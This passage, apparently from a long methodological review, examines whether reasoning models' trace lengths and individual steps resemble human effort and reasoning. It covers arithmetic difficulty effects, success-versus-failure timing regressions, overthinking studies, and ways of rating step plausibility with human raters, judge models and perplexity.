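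Following the reply to Vankov and colleagues, Hu and Wang also checked whether the models wrote more for sums that people find harder. They compared addition with subtraction, sums without a carry with sums that need one, sums of two numbers with sums of three, and sums of one-digit numbers with sums of two-digit numbers. They tested each of these four contrasts in digits and in words for both models, which made 16 comparisons at each effort setting.

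The harder sums had longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons, including all 32 at low and medium effort. The exception came at high effort, when GPT-OSS-20B added one- and two-digit numbers written as words, and it was nearly a tie. People also took longer on the harder sums in all eight human comparisons, and significantly longer in six.

These 48 comparisons amount to far fewer independent ones. The effort setting barely changed the arithmetic traces, so the three settings nearly repeat a single measurement. The two models are closely related, and the sums in words test the same kinds of difficulty as the sums in digits. Chance is still a poor explanation, since even eight fair coins would all land heads only once in 256 tries on average.

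A larger worry is that almost any solver that writes out its steps would show most of these effects. Adding three numbers takes one more operation than adding two, and writing out that operation makes the trace longer. A program that writes out its steps at length would therefore pass this comparison even if it were nothing like a person.

Carrying is a better test because it doesn't make the problem longer. The sum 47 + 35 has as many digits as 42 + 35, and a solver has to look at the digits to notice that 7 + 5 is more than 9. People took significantly longer on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits (p = 0.007), but not when they were written in words (p = 0.26). Unlike the smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B matched this pattern, with a significant effect for digits at all three settings (p < 0.03).

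Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing too much is unlikely to produce such a specific pattern, and that the larger model's better match is further evidence against that explanation. The carry effect does suggest that trace length responds to something more specific than question length. The rest of the argument is weaker. An effect that is significant in one format but not in another may be the same size in both, so they would have to test the difference between formats directly. The claim about model size rests on two models, though Arthur's single runs on abductive problems give it some support, since the larger GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models each matched people better than the smaller model of the same family.

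Hu and Wang's result for one- and two-digit numbers can be consistent with that of Vankov and colleagues, who found similar trace lengths for the two, because a difference can be small and still go in the same direction nearly every time. Hu and Wang mainly count how often the harder sum has the longer trace, while Vankov and colleagues expected the model's measured effort to grow by a similar amount to people's.

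### Scaffolding

Hu's own letter questioned whether traces record effort at all. By Hu and Wang's account, it argued that a trace may be "performative scaffolding". Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so the trace can steer the model towards a correct answer without describing the computation that produces it. The trace's length would then depend on how much of such text the model has learned to produce, which need not match the difficulty of the problem.

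In support of this possibility, Arthur cites an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens could replace a chain of thought on some tasks. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) tested the link between trace length and problem difficulty in *Performative Thinking?* by training models from scratch on worked derivations. They criticise the common assumption that a longer trace means a model has adapted its computation to a harder problem, and they call the correlation "brittle" in their title.

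De Varda and colleagues replied that traces "need not be faithful to account for the cost of human thinking", as their title puts it. Hu and Wang agree, and compare traces with think-aloud records, which don't fully reveal human thinking either. A trace's length can be informative even when its content isn't. For example, if someone hums while doing a sum and stops when they have the answer, a listener can time the sum without learning how they did it.

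This is a good answer to the complaint that the text may misdescribe the computation, but it doesn't show that the text's length measures effort accurately. The humming works as a clock only because it stops when the work stops. A reasoning model may continue writing after it has found the answer, as in the invented trace where it reached −44, then wrote "wait" and checked the answer by adding 86. Some of that extra text may be useful checking and some may be habit, and a token count includes both without distinguishing them.

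Hu and Wang argue that if traces were pure scaffolding, their length should be only loosely related to a problem's structure, or related only through obvious features such as question length. The carry effect is their best evidence against this, but it doesn't rule out that the model has learned subtler signs of difficulty. They don't claim to settle whether traces are faithful.

They also acknowledge that a token count is a coarse measure, because two tokens can involve different amounts of useful work. They suggest looking at how many of the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation that produce a token, contribute to each one. If tokens in a long trace needed very little of this processing, the case that long traces contain padding would be much stronger.

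### A program that pads its output

A thought experiment shows that the first of the four claims can hold without the others. Suppose a program subtracts numbers in a single operation and also has a table of the average time people took on each problem. Given 42 − 86, it computes −44 immediately, finds 6 seconds in its table, and writes 60 words of filler, ten for each second, before giving the answer. This is an updated version of Pylyshyn's program, which prints a reaction time beside each answer.

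The program's length-time alignment is a perfect 1, even though it does the same amount of work for every subtraction. Problems that are harder for people are no harder for it, and its process is nothing like theirs. It would also pass all of Hu and Wang's arithmetic comparisons, including the one for carrying, and it would avoid DeepSeek-R1's mistake with squaring as long as people took longer over the compound task. None of these tests can reveal the difference, because they all measure whether trace length follows human difficulty.

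The perfect correlation could itself reveal that the program is using a table. In the earlier example of forty people solving subtractions, noise limited even a perfect measure of difficulty to a correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 1 means that the program has copied the noise too. If another forty people solved the same problems, the program's correlation with their averages would drop to about 0.64 (the reliability of the averages), while the perfect measure's correlation would stay at about 0.8. New problems would reveal the table even faster, since they aren't in it.

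Nobody gave DeepSeek-R1 a table of human times, so a more realistic possibility is a program that writes more when a problem looks hard. It could have learned from human text which kinds of problem tend to come with long explanations. As Arthur warns, it could then write more about the harder forms of syllogism without doing any more reasoning. Its trace lengths would still track human times for new people and new problems, so detecting it requires other tests.

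| Test | Program with a table of human times | Program that guesses difficulty | Solver that needs its trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a new group of people | correlation drops | no systematic drop | no systematic drop |
| Set new problems | no entry to look up | length follows apparent difficulty | length follows the work required |
| Remove the trace or cut it short | same answers | same answers | more errors, mostly where traces were long |
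| Set problems that look hard but are easy | short, if people are quick | long | short |
| Repeat the same problem many times | same length every time | much the same length | length depends on the route taken |

Removing the trace is the most useful test so far, and on five of six tasks, Vankov and colleagues got the results that both padding programs would produce. But those tasks may be too easy for gpt-oss-120b, so the traces could still matter on harder problems. A better test would use problems that the model usually gets wrong without a trace, cut the traces short at several points, and check whether the model needs the most text to answer the problems with the longest traces.

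Problems that look harder or easier than they are would distinguish the guesser from the solver. For example, a person can see immediately that 4,317 × 86 × 0 is 0. A solver that notices the zero can stop there, while a guesser that relies on the size of the numbers would write a long trace. Arthur's abductive problems also give a guesser fewer cues about difficulty, so the correlations on them are better evidence that trace length measures effort than similar correlations for syllogisms.

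Running each program several times on the same problem could show that neither depends on its trace. Each sets its trace length from the problem alone, before doing any work, so a bad start wouldn't make the trace longer. A solver that does depend on its trace would write more on attempts where it took a wrong path and had to backtrack.

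## Whether people and models spend extra time on the same attempts

Length-time alignment uses a single human time for each problem, usually an average over many people, so it ignores differences between attempts at the same problem. One person may solve a puzzle after ten minutes, while another gives up on it after two. Wang distinguishes difficulty registration, which is how much longer a solver works on harder problems, from deliberation allocation, which is how a solver distributes further work after meeting a difficulty. A correlation across problems doesn't separate the two. To measure allocation, Wang compares how long successful and failed attempts at the same problem last.

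Two solvers can agree completely on the first and be opposites on the second. In this invented example, half of the attempts at each puzzle succeed.

| Invented puzzle | Person, solved | Person, failed | Person, average | Model, solved | Model, failed | Model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 40 s | 50 s | 400 tokens | 600 tokens | 500 tokens |
| B | 120 s | 80 s | 100 s | 800 tokens | 1,200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
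| C | 240 s | 160 s | 200 s | 1,600 tokens | 2,400 tokens | 2,000 tokens |

The person's average time and the model's average length both double from A to B and again from B to C, so length-time alignment is a perfect 1. But the person spends 50% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while the model writes 50% more on failed attempts.

### Comparing attempts at the same puzzle

Failed attempts tend to be longer in almost any set of problems of mixed difficulty, because hard problems cause both failures and long traces. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on trivial puzzles to 5.7% on puzzles that are hard for people. Over the same range, the tested models' average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Token count therefore correlated negatively with accuracy, mainly because of puzzle difficulty.

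Wang removes this effect with a regression that gives each problem its own baseline, known as a fixed effect:

log duration = baseline for the problem + b × success

Success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a positive b means successful attempts last longer than failed ones at the same problem. In the invented table, b is ln 1.5, or 0.405, for the person and −0.405 for the model. A joint regression on people and models also estimates the difference between their slopes, called the interaction, which would be −0.81 here.

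The real data come from the release by de Varda and colleagues and cover six reasoning models on three of their tasks.

| Task | Human attempts | Model attempts | b for people | b for models | Interaction in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC grid puzzles | 4,091 | 1,637 | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 1,536 | 864 | +0.10 (p = 0.087) | −0.33 (p = 0.013) | −0.41 |
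| Relational reasoning | 20,052 | 348 | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. Both percentages assume that the logarithms are natural. The pattern was weaker on the intuitive problems, and the human slope there could be due to chance.

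The results for the relational problems are harder to interpret. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups. In the joint regression, which used the 58 problems both groups attempted, the models' slope became negative (−0.50).

The joint regression may have caused this reversal. It uses one baseline per problem for both people and models, and these baselines are almost entirely human because people supplied all but 348 of the 13,888 observations. If trace lengths grow more steeply with difficulty than human times do, the baselines correct for only part of that growth. The rest looks like extra length on failures, because the models fail mostly on hard problems. The separate slopes are safer to rely on, though each model got only five to eight relational problems wrong. On the grid puzzles, the separate slopes differ by 0.51 instead of 0.66,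 so the contrast between people and models is smaller but still present.

People may have spent longer on the grid puzzles they got right partly because editing the grid takes time, and people who give up early skip that editing. Longer human attempts included more grid edits, which Wang takes as a sign of continued engagement. But editing can't be the whole explanation, because people also spent longer on the relational problems they got right, which only require choosing between two answers.

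Each model attempted each problem only once, so the regression compares different models on the same puzzle and can't compare one model's successes and failures at that puzzle. A puzzle that is unusually hard for QwQ-32B could lead it to produce both a long trace and a wrong answer, even if its failures at that puzzle are usually no longer than its successes. Models also solved the grid puzzles in only 247 of 1,637 attempts, which leaves few successes to compare with the failures.

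The human records don't identify participants, so the slopes describe a population of attempts, as Wang acknowledges, and not how any one person decides when to stop. Careful people may be both slower and more accurate than careless ones, which would make successful attempts longer on average even if no individual spent longer on their successes than on their failures.

### Many runs at the same question

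Repeated runs can fill the gap on the model side. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) ran four reasoning models 20 times on each question from three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, then compared the shortest and longest traces for each question. On the mathematics questions, the shortest traces of LN-Super-49B, a model based on Llama, led to the right answer 63.4% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the longest. For the R1-0528 version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 83.3% and 58.9%.

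The same models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on the hardest third of the questions as on the easiest third. But among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more likely to fail, except on the hardest third of the science questions, where correct attempts were about as long as wrong ones or slightly longer.

Researchers can't collect matching data from people, because anyone who tries a puzzle 20 times will remember the earlier tries. They could at least record who made each attempt and compare the time it took with that person's usual time.

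*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drew 100 responses per question from reasoning models and kept only the questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Wrong responses were longer on average, and the gap was largest on difficult competition mathematics. Ordinary language models showed no stable difference in length. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also found that shorter traces for the same question were generally more accurate, especially in harder mathematics, but the share of failed steps in a trace predicted accuracy more consistently than its length did.

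Comparisons between answers to different questions are weaker evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that wrong answers took 1.23 times as many tokens as correct ones on average across 25 models, and 1.86 times as many for GPT-5. Some of that gap presumably comes from harder questions.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters on a test about what people in a story believe others believe. Most of these long, wrong responses were to the more complex questions. The researchers also capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. English text averages roughly four or five characters per token, which puts the cap at about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so it may have cut off many of these responses before they reached an answer. When the researchers instead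 stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48% to 71%, which would fit this explanation.

Accuracy can also peak at a middle length, so longer traces aren't always worse. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled many answers from three Qwen3 models and grouped questions by how often each model solved them. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as that question's average correct trace, or slightly shorter, and fell as traces got shorter or longer than that. Length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always or hardly ever solved. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found that very short and very long responses did worse, although the shortest sampled response was already correct for more than 60% of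 questions.

The extra text in failed attempts often consists of changes of direction. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the mathematics traces. R1-32B, a distilled model, used them an average of 95 times in correct traces and 352 times in wrong ones. In almost all their comparisons, wrong traces contained more of these words than correct traces of similar length. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that backtracking in wrong traces occurs in repeated bursts that continue near the end. By one of its definitions of a burst, correct traces on a 2024 mathematics competition had about 1.2 bursts and wrong ones about 3.9.

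Wang's results are similar. At comparable lengths, the models' failed traces contained more hedging on the grid puzzles and more repeated wording on the relational problems. All this suggests that traces are often long because the model has made a mistake. It then has to write more to correct the mistake, and it is also less likely to reach the right answer, so its long failures needn't come from a policy of working harder on attempts that are unlikely to succeed.

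### When further thought seems worth its cost

Wang interprets the difference between people and models in terms of resource rationality, the idea that a solver with limited time should continue only while further thought is worth its cost. If V is the expected value of stopping now and giving the best available answer, the value of one more step is:

value of continuing = expected increase in V − cost of the step

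Suppose solving a puzzle earns someone 100 points and another minute of work takes away 5. If the minute would raise their chance of success from 30% to 40%, it gains them 10 points on average, so they should continue. If it would raise the chance only to 32%, it gains them 2, so they should stop. The puzzle may be equally hard in both cases, but in the first they still have a promising idea to try.

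On this account, a person may fail quickly because they see little chance of progress. People can also fail after a long search that seemed worthwhile throughout, and the grid puzzle records contain both kinds of failure. A model may continue longer because it overestimates what another step will achieve, or because it expects the same progress as a person but gives almost no weight to the extra tokens used. In the example, a solver that lost 1 point per minute instead of 5 would continue in both cases.

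The durations can't distinguish these two explanations. The account is also flexible enough to fit almost any result. Wang notes that it can explain the relational problems, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models, because continued search can help either succeed. These data don't confirm the account, but it can help researchers choose the next experiment.

Wang proposes such an experiment, which randomly assigns different token limits to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and asks for an answer when the model finishes or reaches its limit. If accuracy rises with the limit, the extra reasoning is useful on average, even if the longest runs usually fail. If accuracy levels off while traces continue to grow, the additional text does little to improve accuracy.

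Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran a simpler version, cutting off the reasoning and prompting for an immediate answer. Severe cuts reduced the accuracy of reasoning models to about that of ordinary models. The reasoning models therefore needed much of their reasoning on those questions, even though longer attempts at the same question failed more often.

### Two problems in one prompt

Models can also misallocate effort between problems. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, reasoned that solving two unrelated problems together should take about the total work of solving each separately. The Decoder's report on DeepSeek-R1 was based on this paper. The model averaged 1,197 tokens when squaring a number and 817 when adding and then squaring. The paper reports 38% accuracy for squaring alone and 50% for the combined task, so the model did worse on the simpler question,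 whereas The Decoder reported the opposite. If the researchers used eight runs here, as in their main tests, the difference is one correct answer.

In the main test, the researchers paired questions from different branches of mathematics to make 250 joined problems, such as one about a walk across a field followed by an equation. They ran each model eight times on each question alone and on each joined problem. They then averaged the absolute difference between the joined length and the sum of the separate lengths, and divided it by the average sum. A perfectly additive model would score 0.

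None of the eleven models in the current version scored close to 0. Their scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the only closed model, scored 0.34. Random variation between runs would keep even an additive model above 0, but it can't explain why most joined problems got less reasoning than the sum of their parts. In an extreme case, a small distilled model wrote about 2,177 tokens on a counting question and 3,547 on a polynomial question, and always got both right. When given the two together, it wrote 732 tokens instead of the expected 5,724, and its accuracy fell to 25%.

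The same models did well on a test of whether they write more as a problem gets longer. Zhang and colleagues took 40 question templates and made 30 versions of each by repeating an operation between one and 30 times. The rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the average trace length was at least 0.96 for ten of the models and 0.875 for the weakest. A model can therefore write more as a problem gets longer and still write much less reasoning for two problems posed together than it writes in total when they are posed separately.

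Less reasoning on joined problems isn't necessarily a fault. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that putting 15 questions in one prompt cut reasoning from 2,950 tokens to 710 on average, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. The separate traces may therefore be longer than necessary, and joining the problems may remove some of the excess.

When Zhang and colleagues filtered stock hedges, filler and duplicate sentences out of two models' traces, 86% and 93% of the text remained. Obvious padding therefore can't account for gaps of this size, though the filter would miss redundant checking that uses no stock phrases. They also fine-tuned four models on correct traces in which the length for a combined problem was close to the sum of the lengths for its parts. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3%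 after training on randomly chosen correct traces. This suggests that additive effort goes with better reasoning in these models.

The test also compares models with an ideal solver, and Zhang and colleagues didn't time people on the joined problems. People may hurry when they see two questions instead of one, or carry a method over from the first to the second. If a model's effort on a joined problem doesn't equal its total effort on the two questions separately, it departs from the ideal, but we can't tell whether it also departs from human effort until someone times people on the joined problems.

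## Judging whether individual steps are plausible

Researchers can look beyond a trace's length and ask of each step whether a person would take it at that point. To make this exact, they could name a group of people and define a step's plausibility as the share of that group who would take it next:

plausibility of step k = P(a person takes step k | the problem and steps 1 to k − 1)

A step can be plausible without being valid (following from what came before) or useful (bringing the solver closer to the answer). The table rates some invented ways to begin 42 − 86.

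| First step | Valid | Useful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "86 is bigger, so I'll work out 86 − 42" | yes | yes | yes |
| "6 − 2 is 4 and 8 − 4 is 4, so it's 44" | no | no | for some children |
| "Both numbers are even" | yes | no | occasionally |
| "42 − 1 is 41", to begin counting down | yes | a little | no |

Faithfulness has no column because it depends on what the model computed as well as on the step.

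*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses a looser definition, by which an explanation is plausible if it fits human reasoning and seems convincing and logical to people. But a clever step in a proof can convince readers who would never have thought of it. Most studies measure how convincing or easy to follow a step is, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether a person would take it.

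Plausible steps are also weak evidence about the process behind them. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models' explanations look like human inference because the models learned from human texts full of such inferences. If so, a model could write plausible steps whether or not its computation resembled human reasoning. Suppose a human-like process produces a plausible step 95% of the time, a very different process does so 90% of the time, and we initially consider the two equally likely. A plausible step should then raise the probability of a human-like process from 50% to only 51%, while an implausible step should lower it to 33%.

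People's judgements of a step may also be only weakly related to its effect on the model. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.15 between a step's effect on the model's answer and people's ratings of how well the step supported that answer.

### A common fallacy and an exhaustive search

From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 139 participants, choosing among nine responses to each syllogism, reached it only 3% of the time. The fallacy is therefore a very plausible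 step, while the valid inference has a plausibility of about 0.03.

The PaLM 2 models that Eisape and colleagues tested also tended to be confidently wrong on the three syllogisms that most reliably mislead people. Newer models are more accurate. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models got more than 95% of syllogisms right. Such a model would probably avoid the fallacy about chemists and so take a less plausible step. However, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that stronger models' errors more often matched those predicted by a theory of human reasoning, so a model's mistakes can become more plausible as its ability grows.

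The definition can give an exhaustive search a high score. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest multiple of 7 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. A person might notice that the number must be one more than a multiple of 60, then try 61, 121, 181, 241 and finally 301, which works. A model could instead test every number from 1 to 301, which gives the right answer, but nobody would do it by hand. Only the decision to test every number is implausible, because once a solver has rejected 157, the obvious next step is to test 158. If that decision scored 0.01 and the other 300 steps scored 0.9, the average would still be almost 0.9.

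The score also depends on how raters understand "at that point". A rater who imagines having done 157 divisions by hand would expect a person to give up or look for a shortcut, while one who just reads the list would expect the divisions to continue.

*Creativity or Brute Force?* avoids this problem by classifying whole solutions. Signs of brute force include guess-and-check and calculations a person couldn't feasibly do. OpenAI's o3 labeled the solutions. All seven models sometimes used brute force on problems where the human solution did not, though the more capable models did so less often. The paper notes that people also resort to brute force when they can't see a solution, so a short search may still be human-like.

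### Asking people

Researchers show people the problem, the trace so far and the next step, and ask them to rate how plausible that step is, often from 1 to 5. They average the scores and check how well the raters agree, for instance with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also suits rating scales.

Raters agree well when they only have to classify text. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), five annotators sorted 402 model outputs into five categories, such as paraphrase and explicit reasoning, with an alpha of 0.87. A detailed marking scheme can also produce consistent scores. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a second person mark 50 school students' mathematics solutions. The two marks were identical 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

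Agreement can be much worse when people judge how well a model has reasoned. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators judged whether model-written legal analyses contained each required step. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.14, because they gave the same answer in nearly every case and chance alone would have produced about 96.5% agreement. When they rated how fully the model had carried out each step, alpha was 0.09. The steps may have varied too little for the raters to distinguish, but even so, these ratings can't show which steps were better.

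### Traces that train well and read badly

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared how useful traces are for training with how people rate them. Each question gave dated facts about someone and asked what overlapped in time, such as which other employer a person had while working for a certain university. The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on four types of trace:

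- DeepSeek-R1's own traces, from questions it answered correctly
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of R1's reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- short, correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts

R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in every model except Qwen3-8B, while the program's traces produced the lowest.

The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States to rate the traces and showed each group of 25 only one type. Everyone saw the same five questions and rated their agreement with statements about each trace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated their workload from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

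| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps (predictability) | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Understood the reasoning (comprehensibility) | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step (comprehensibility) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
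| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but a median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.48, so they are probably averages. An earlier paper on the same study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports that R1's traces scored significantly lower than each of the other types on predictability and comprehensibility (p < 0.001). The workload results are less certain. The difference in mental demand between R1's traces and the explanations was not significant (p = 0.21), which is hard to reconcile with averages of 4.65 and 2.92.

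Predictability is the closest of these ratings to step plausibility, but it also depends on format. Each of the program's traces names the type of overlap and then quotes the relevant facts in the same stock wording, so anyone could anticipate the rest after one example, even though nobody thinking aloud would talk that way. R1 goes through the dates one at a time and writes phrases such as "Wait a minute", which is closer to how people talk but harder to follow. A good think-aloud record can be hard to follow too, so low comprehensibility doesn't make R1's steps less human-like. Even R1's ratings were above the midpoint of 3. A fifth group could rate transcripts of people answering the same questions aloud, which would provide the missing comparison with human reasoning.

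R1's traces were hard to read, but they were also longer and contained more of the date comparisons that the questions require, so the training results don't show that being hard to read made them work better. Traces also didn't have to be valid to be useful for training. In a related test, Qwen3-1.7B reached 64% accuracy after training on traces that cited the wrong facts but ended with the right answer, compared with 53% after training on correct traces. On a second set of questions, training on correct traces led to higher accuracy.

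### Asking another model

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers often give the rating instructions to a language model instead. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compared one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, with ten people who rated the reasoning in 500 responses from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. The judge came within one point of the human score 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. The correlation is the better evidence, since two raters who picked scores at random would be within one point 52% of the time. Judge models can also disagree with each other. In the legal study, alpha between them was 0.41 for how fully steps were carried out and 0.08 for conciseness.

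A judge model may also favour text like its own. Mao and colleagues had experts mark 224 exam solutions by real students and 224 by language models playing students, then gave both sets to four judge models. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts' mark on 68% of the model-written solutions but only 38% of the students' solutions. The other three judges also matched the experts less often on the students' work, by about 12 to 20 percentage points.

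This shows that the judges were less accurate on human work, not that they preferred model work. Untidy writing doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers rewrote 72 inaccurately marked student solutions in a standard format, Gemini's marks were still at least two points off for 89% of them. Choosing a judge from a different model family might reduce self-preference, but it wouldn't fix this problem, because all four judges came from different developers. Researchers should test a judge on steps that people took before using it to assess step plausibility.

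### Using probability as the score

Instead of asking for ratings, researchers can use the probability that a language model trained on human text gives to a step. If the step consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, and C is the problem with all the earlier steps, its perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | C, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

A step with lower perplexity is more expected. If a step has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

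Mao and colleagues mainly used a simpler score, which they call logical likelihood. It uses only the model's prediction for the first token after C, and takes the highest probability given to any token that appears anywhere in the actual next step:

logical likelihood = max p(t | C), over all tokens t in the next step

The researchers then kept the highest value in each passage that contained an error. Longer steps have more tokens and so more chances of a high value, but the researchers reached the same conclusion using perplexity.

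When Qwen3-8B supplied the probabilities, real students' errors scored 0.11 on average, and errors by models playing students scored 0.33. Two other language models produced the same ordering. A measure of human plausibility should score the real students' errors higher, because people actually made them. All three models had further training to act as assistants, so their probabilities no longer reflect human text alone. A model trained only on human writing, including plenty of students' work, might do better.

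Variety among people could also lower the scores. If people solve a problem in twenty equally common ways, each way has a plausibility of only 0.05, even though all twenty are human. A model that always picks the same way would be more predictable than people are. Researchers should therefore compare a model's scores with those of real human steps rather than with a perfect score of 1.

A model can also assign a high probability to a step that people wouldn't take. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of tests of reasoning in language models, one model completes "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore" with "Ann had lunch". Many people make this mistake, but the model also draws the same conclusion from "Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner", which hardly anyone would do. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy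 Across Applied Domains* (2026) recommends treating such probabilities as learned statistical associations and avoiding strong claims about cognition.

An improbable step can even be a merit. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) proposes a similar measure for machine-generated proofs, in which larger steps count for more:

log proof perplexity = Σ(weight × surprise of the step) / Σ weight

Here a high value is meant to show that a proof is not trivial. A brilliant step and a bizarre one could both get a high value, so you can't tell them apart from the value alone.

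### Correctness, fluency and style

Raters may reward a step for being correct instead of judging whether people would take it. Someone who knows logic might give the valid conclusion about chemists a high score, although only 3% of responses in the experiment contained it. A persuasive trace can also influence raters, because its earlier steps often serve as arguments for the next one. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible both people and models rated it.

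Researchers can reduce these effects by asking how many people out of 100 would take the step, and by including some steps for which they already know the number. For example, a rater who says 60 for the valid conclusion about chemists is not estimating what people do.

Asking people to tell a model's text from a person's avoids rating scales, but people can use writing style to tell them apart. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,824 people. Each read a short story and two correct answers to a question about a character's thoughts or actions, one written by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Performance was scored with d′, where 0 is guessing and an unbiased judge with a score of 1 would be right about 69% of the time. People asked to identify the model's answer scored 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. Those asked to identify the person's answer scored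 1.10 when the other answer was by GPT-4 and 0.27 when it was by GPT-5.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the reasoning was human-like. A simple classifier using 12 features of the text, including length, typos and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. Human judges still gave weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. GPT-5 was a much better judge, with scores of about 2 on both tasks, but its explanations were partly wrong. It said greater detail was a sign of a model's answer, yet it tended to attribute more detailed answers to people. A judge model's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to what its scores depend on.

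Beliefs about AI can affect ratings too. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), 90% of people correctly identified the AI-written text, and those who thought AI reasons poorly tended to overrate the logic of human writing. Removing the author's name is therefore not enough to prevent this bias, so researchers could also rewrite all the steps in the same style, as they could with think-aloud transcripts.

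### Whose next step

Raters may also disagree because they have different solvers in mind. An expert may find it odd to work through 42 − 86 column by column, while a beginner would expect it. Their average rating would then describe neither group, so it is better to tell raters which group of solvers to consider and to report experts' and beginners' ratings separately. Experts may misjudge what beginners do, so researchers should check the experts' ratings against records of beginners solving problems.

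Relevant experience helped in the study by Zhao and colleagues, where frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers. Bhambri and colleagues used questions that anyone could follow, but suggest hiring experts to rate traces on mathematics or coding.

### Plausible steps in an implausible whole

Rating every step accurately can still fail to reveal what is strange about a trace, as the search from 1 to 301 shows. Multiplying the plausibilities doesn't help, because any long sequence then looks unlikely. Fifty steps that each have a plausibility of 0.9 have a product of about 0.005, even if a person took them all. A fairer test would compare the whole path with the range of paths that people take, using search graphs like those for the Game of 24.

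Readers can also understand each step easily but misjudge which steps depend on which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took 30 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple arithmetic word problems. To find which earlier sentences a later one depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and checked whether the model still wrote the same later sentence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick which of four earlier sentences the later one depended on. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

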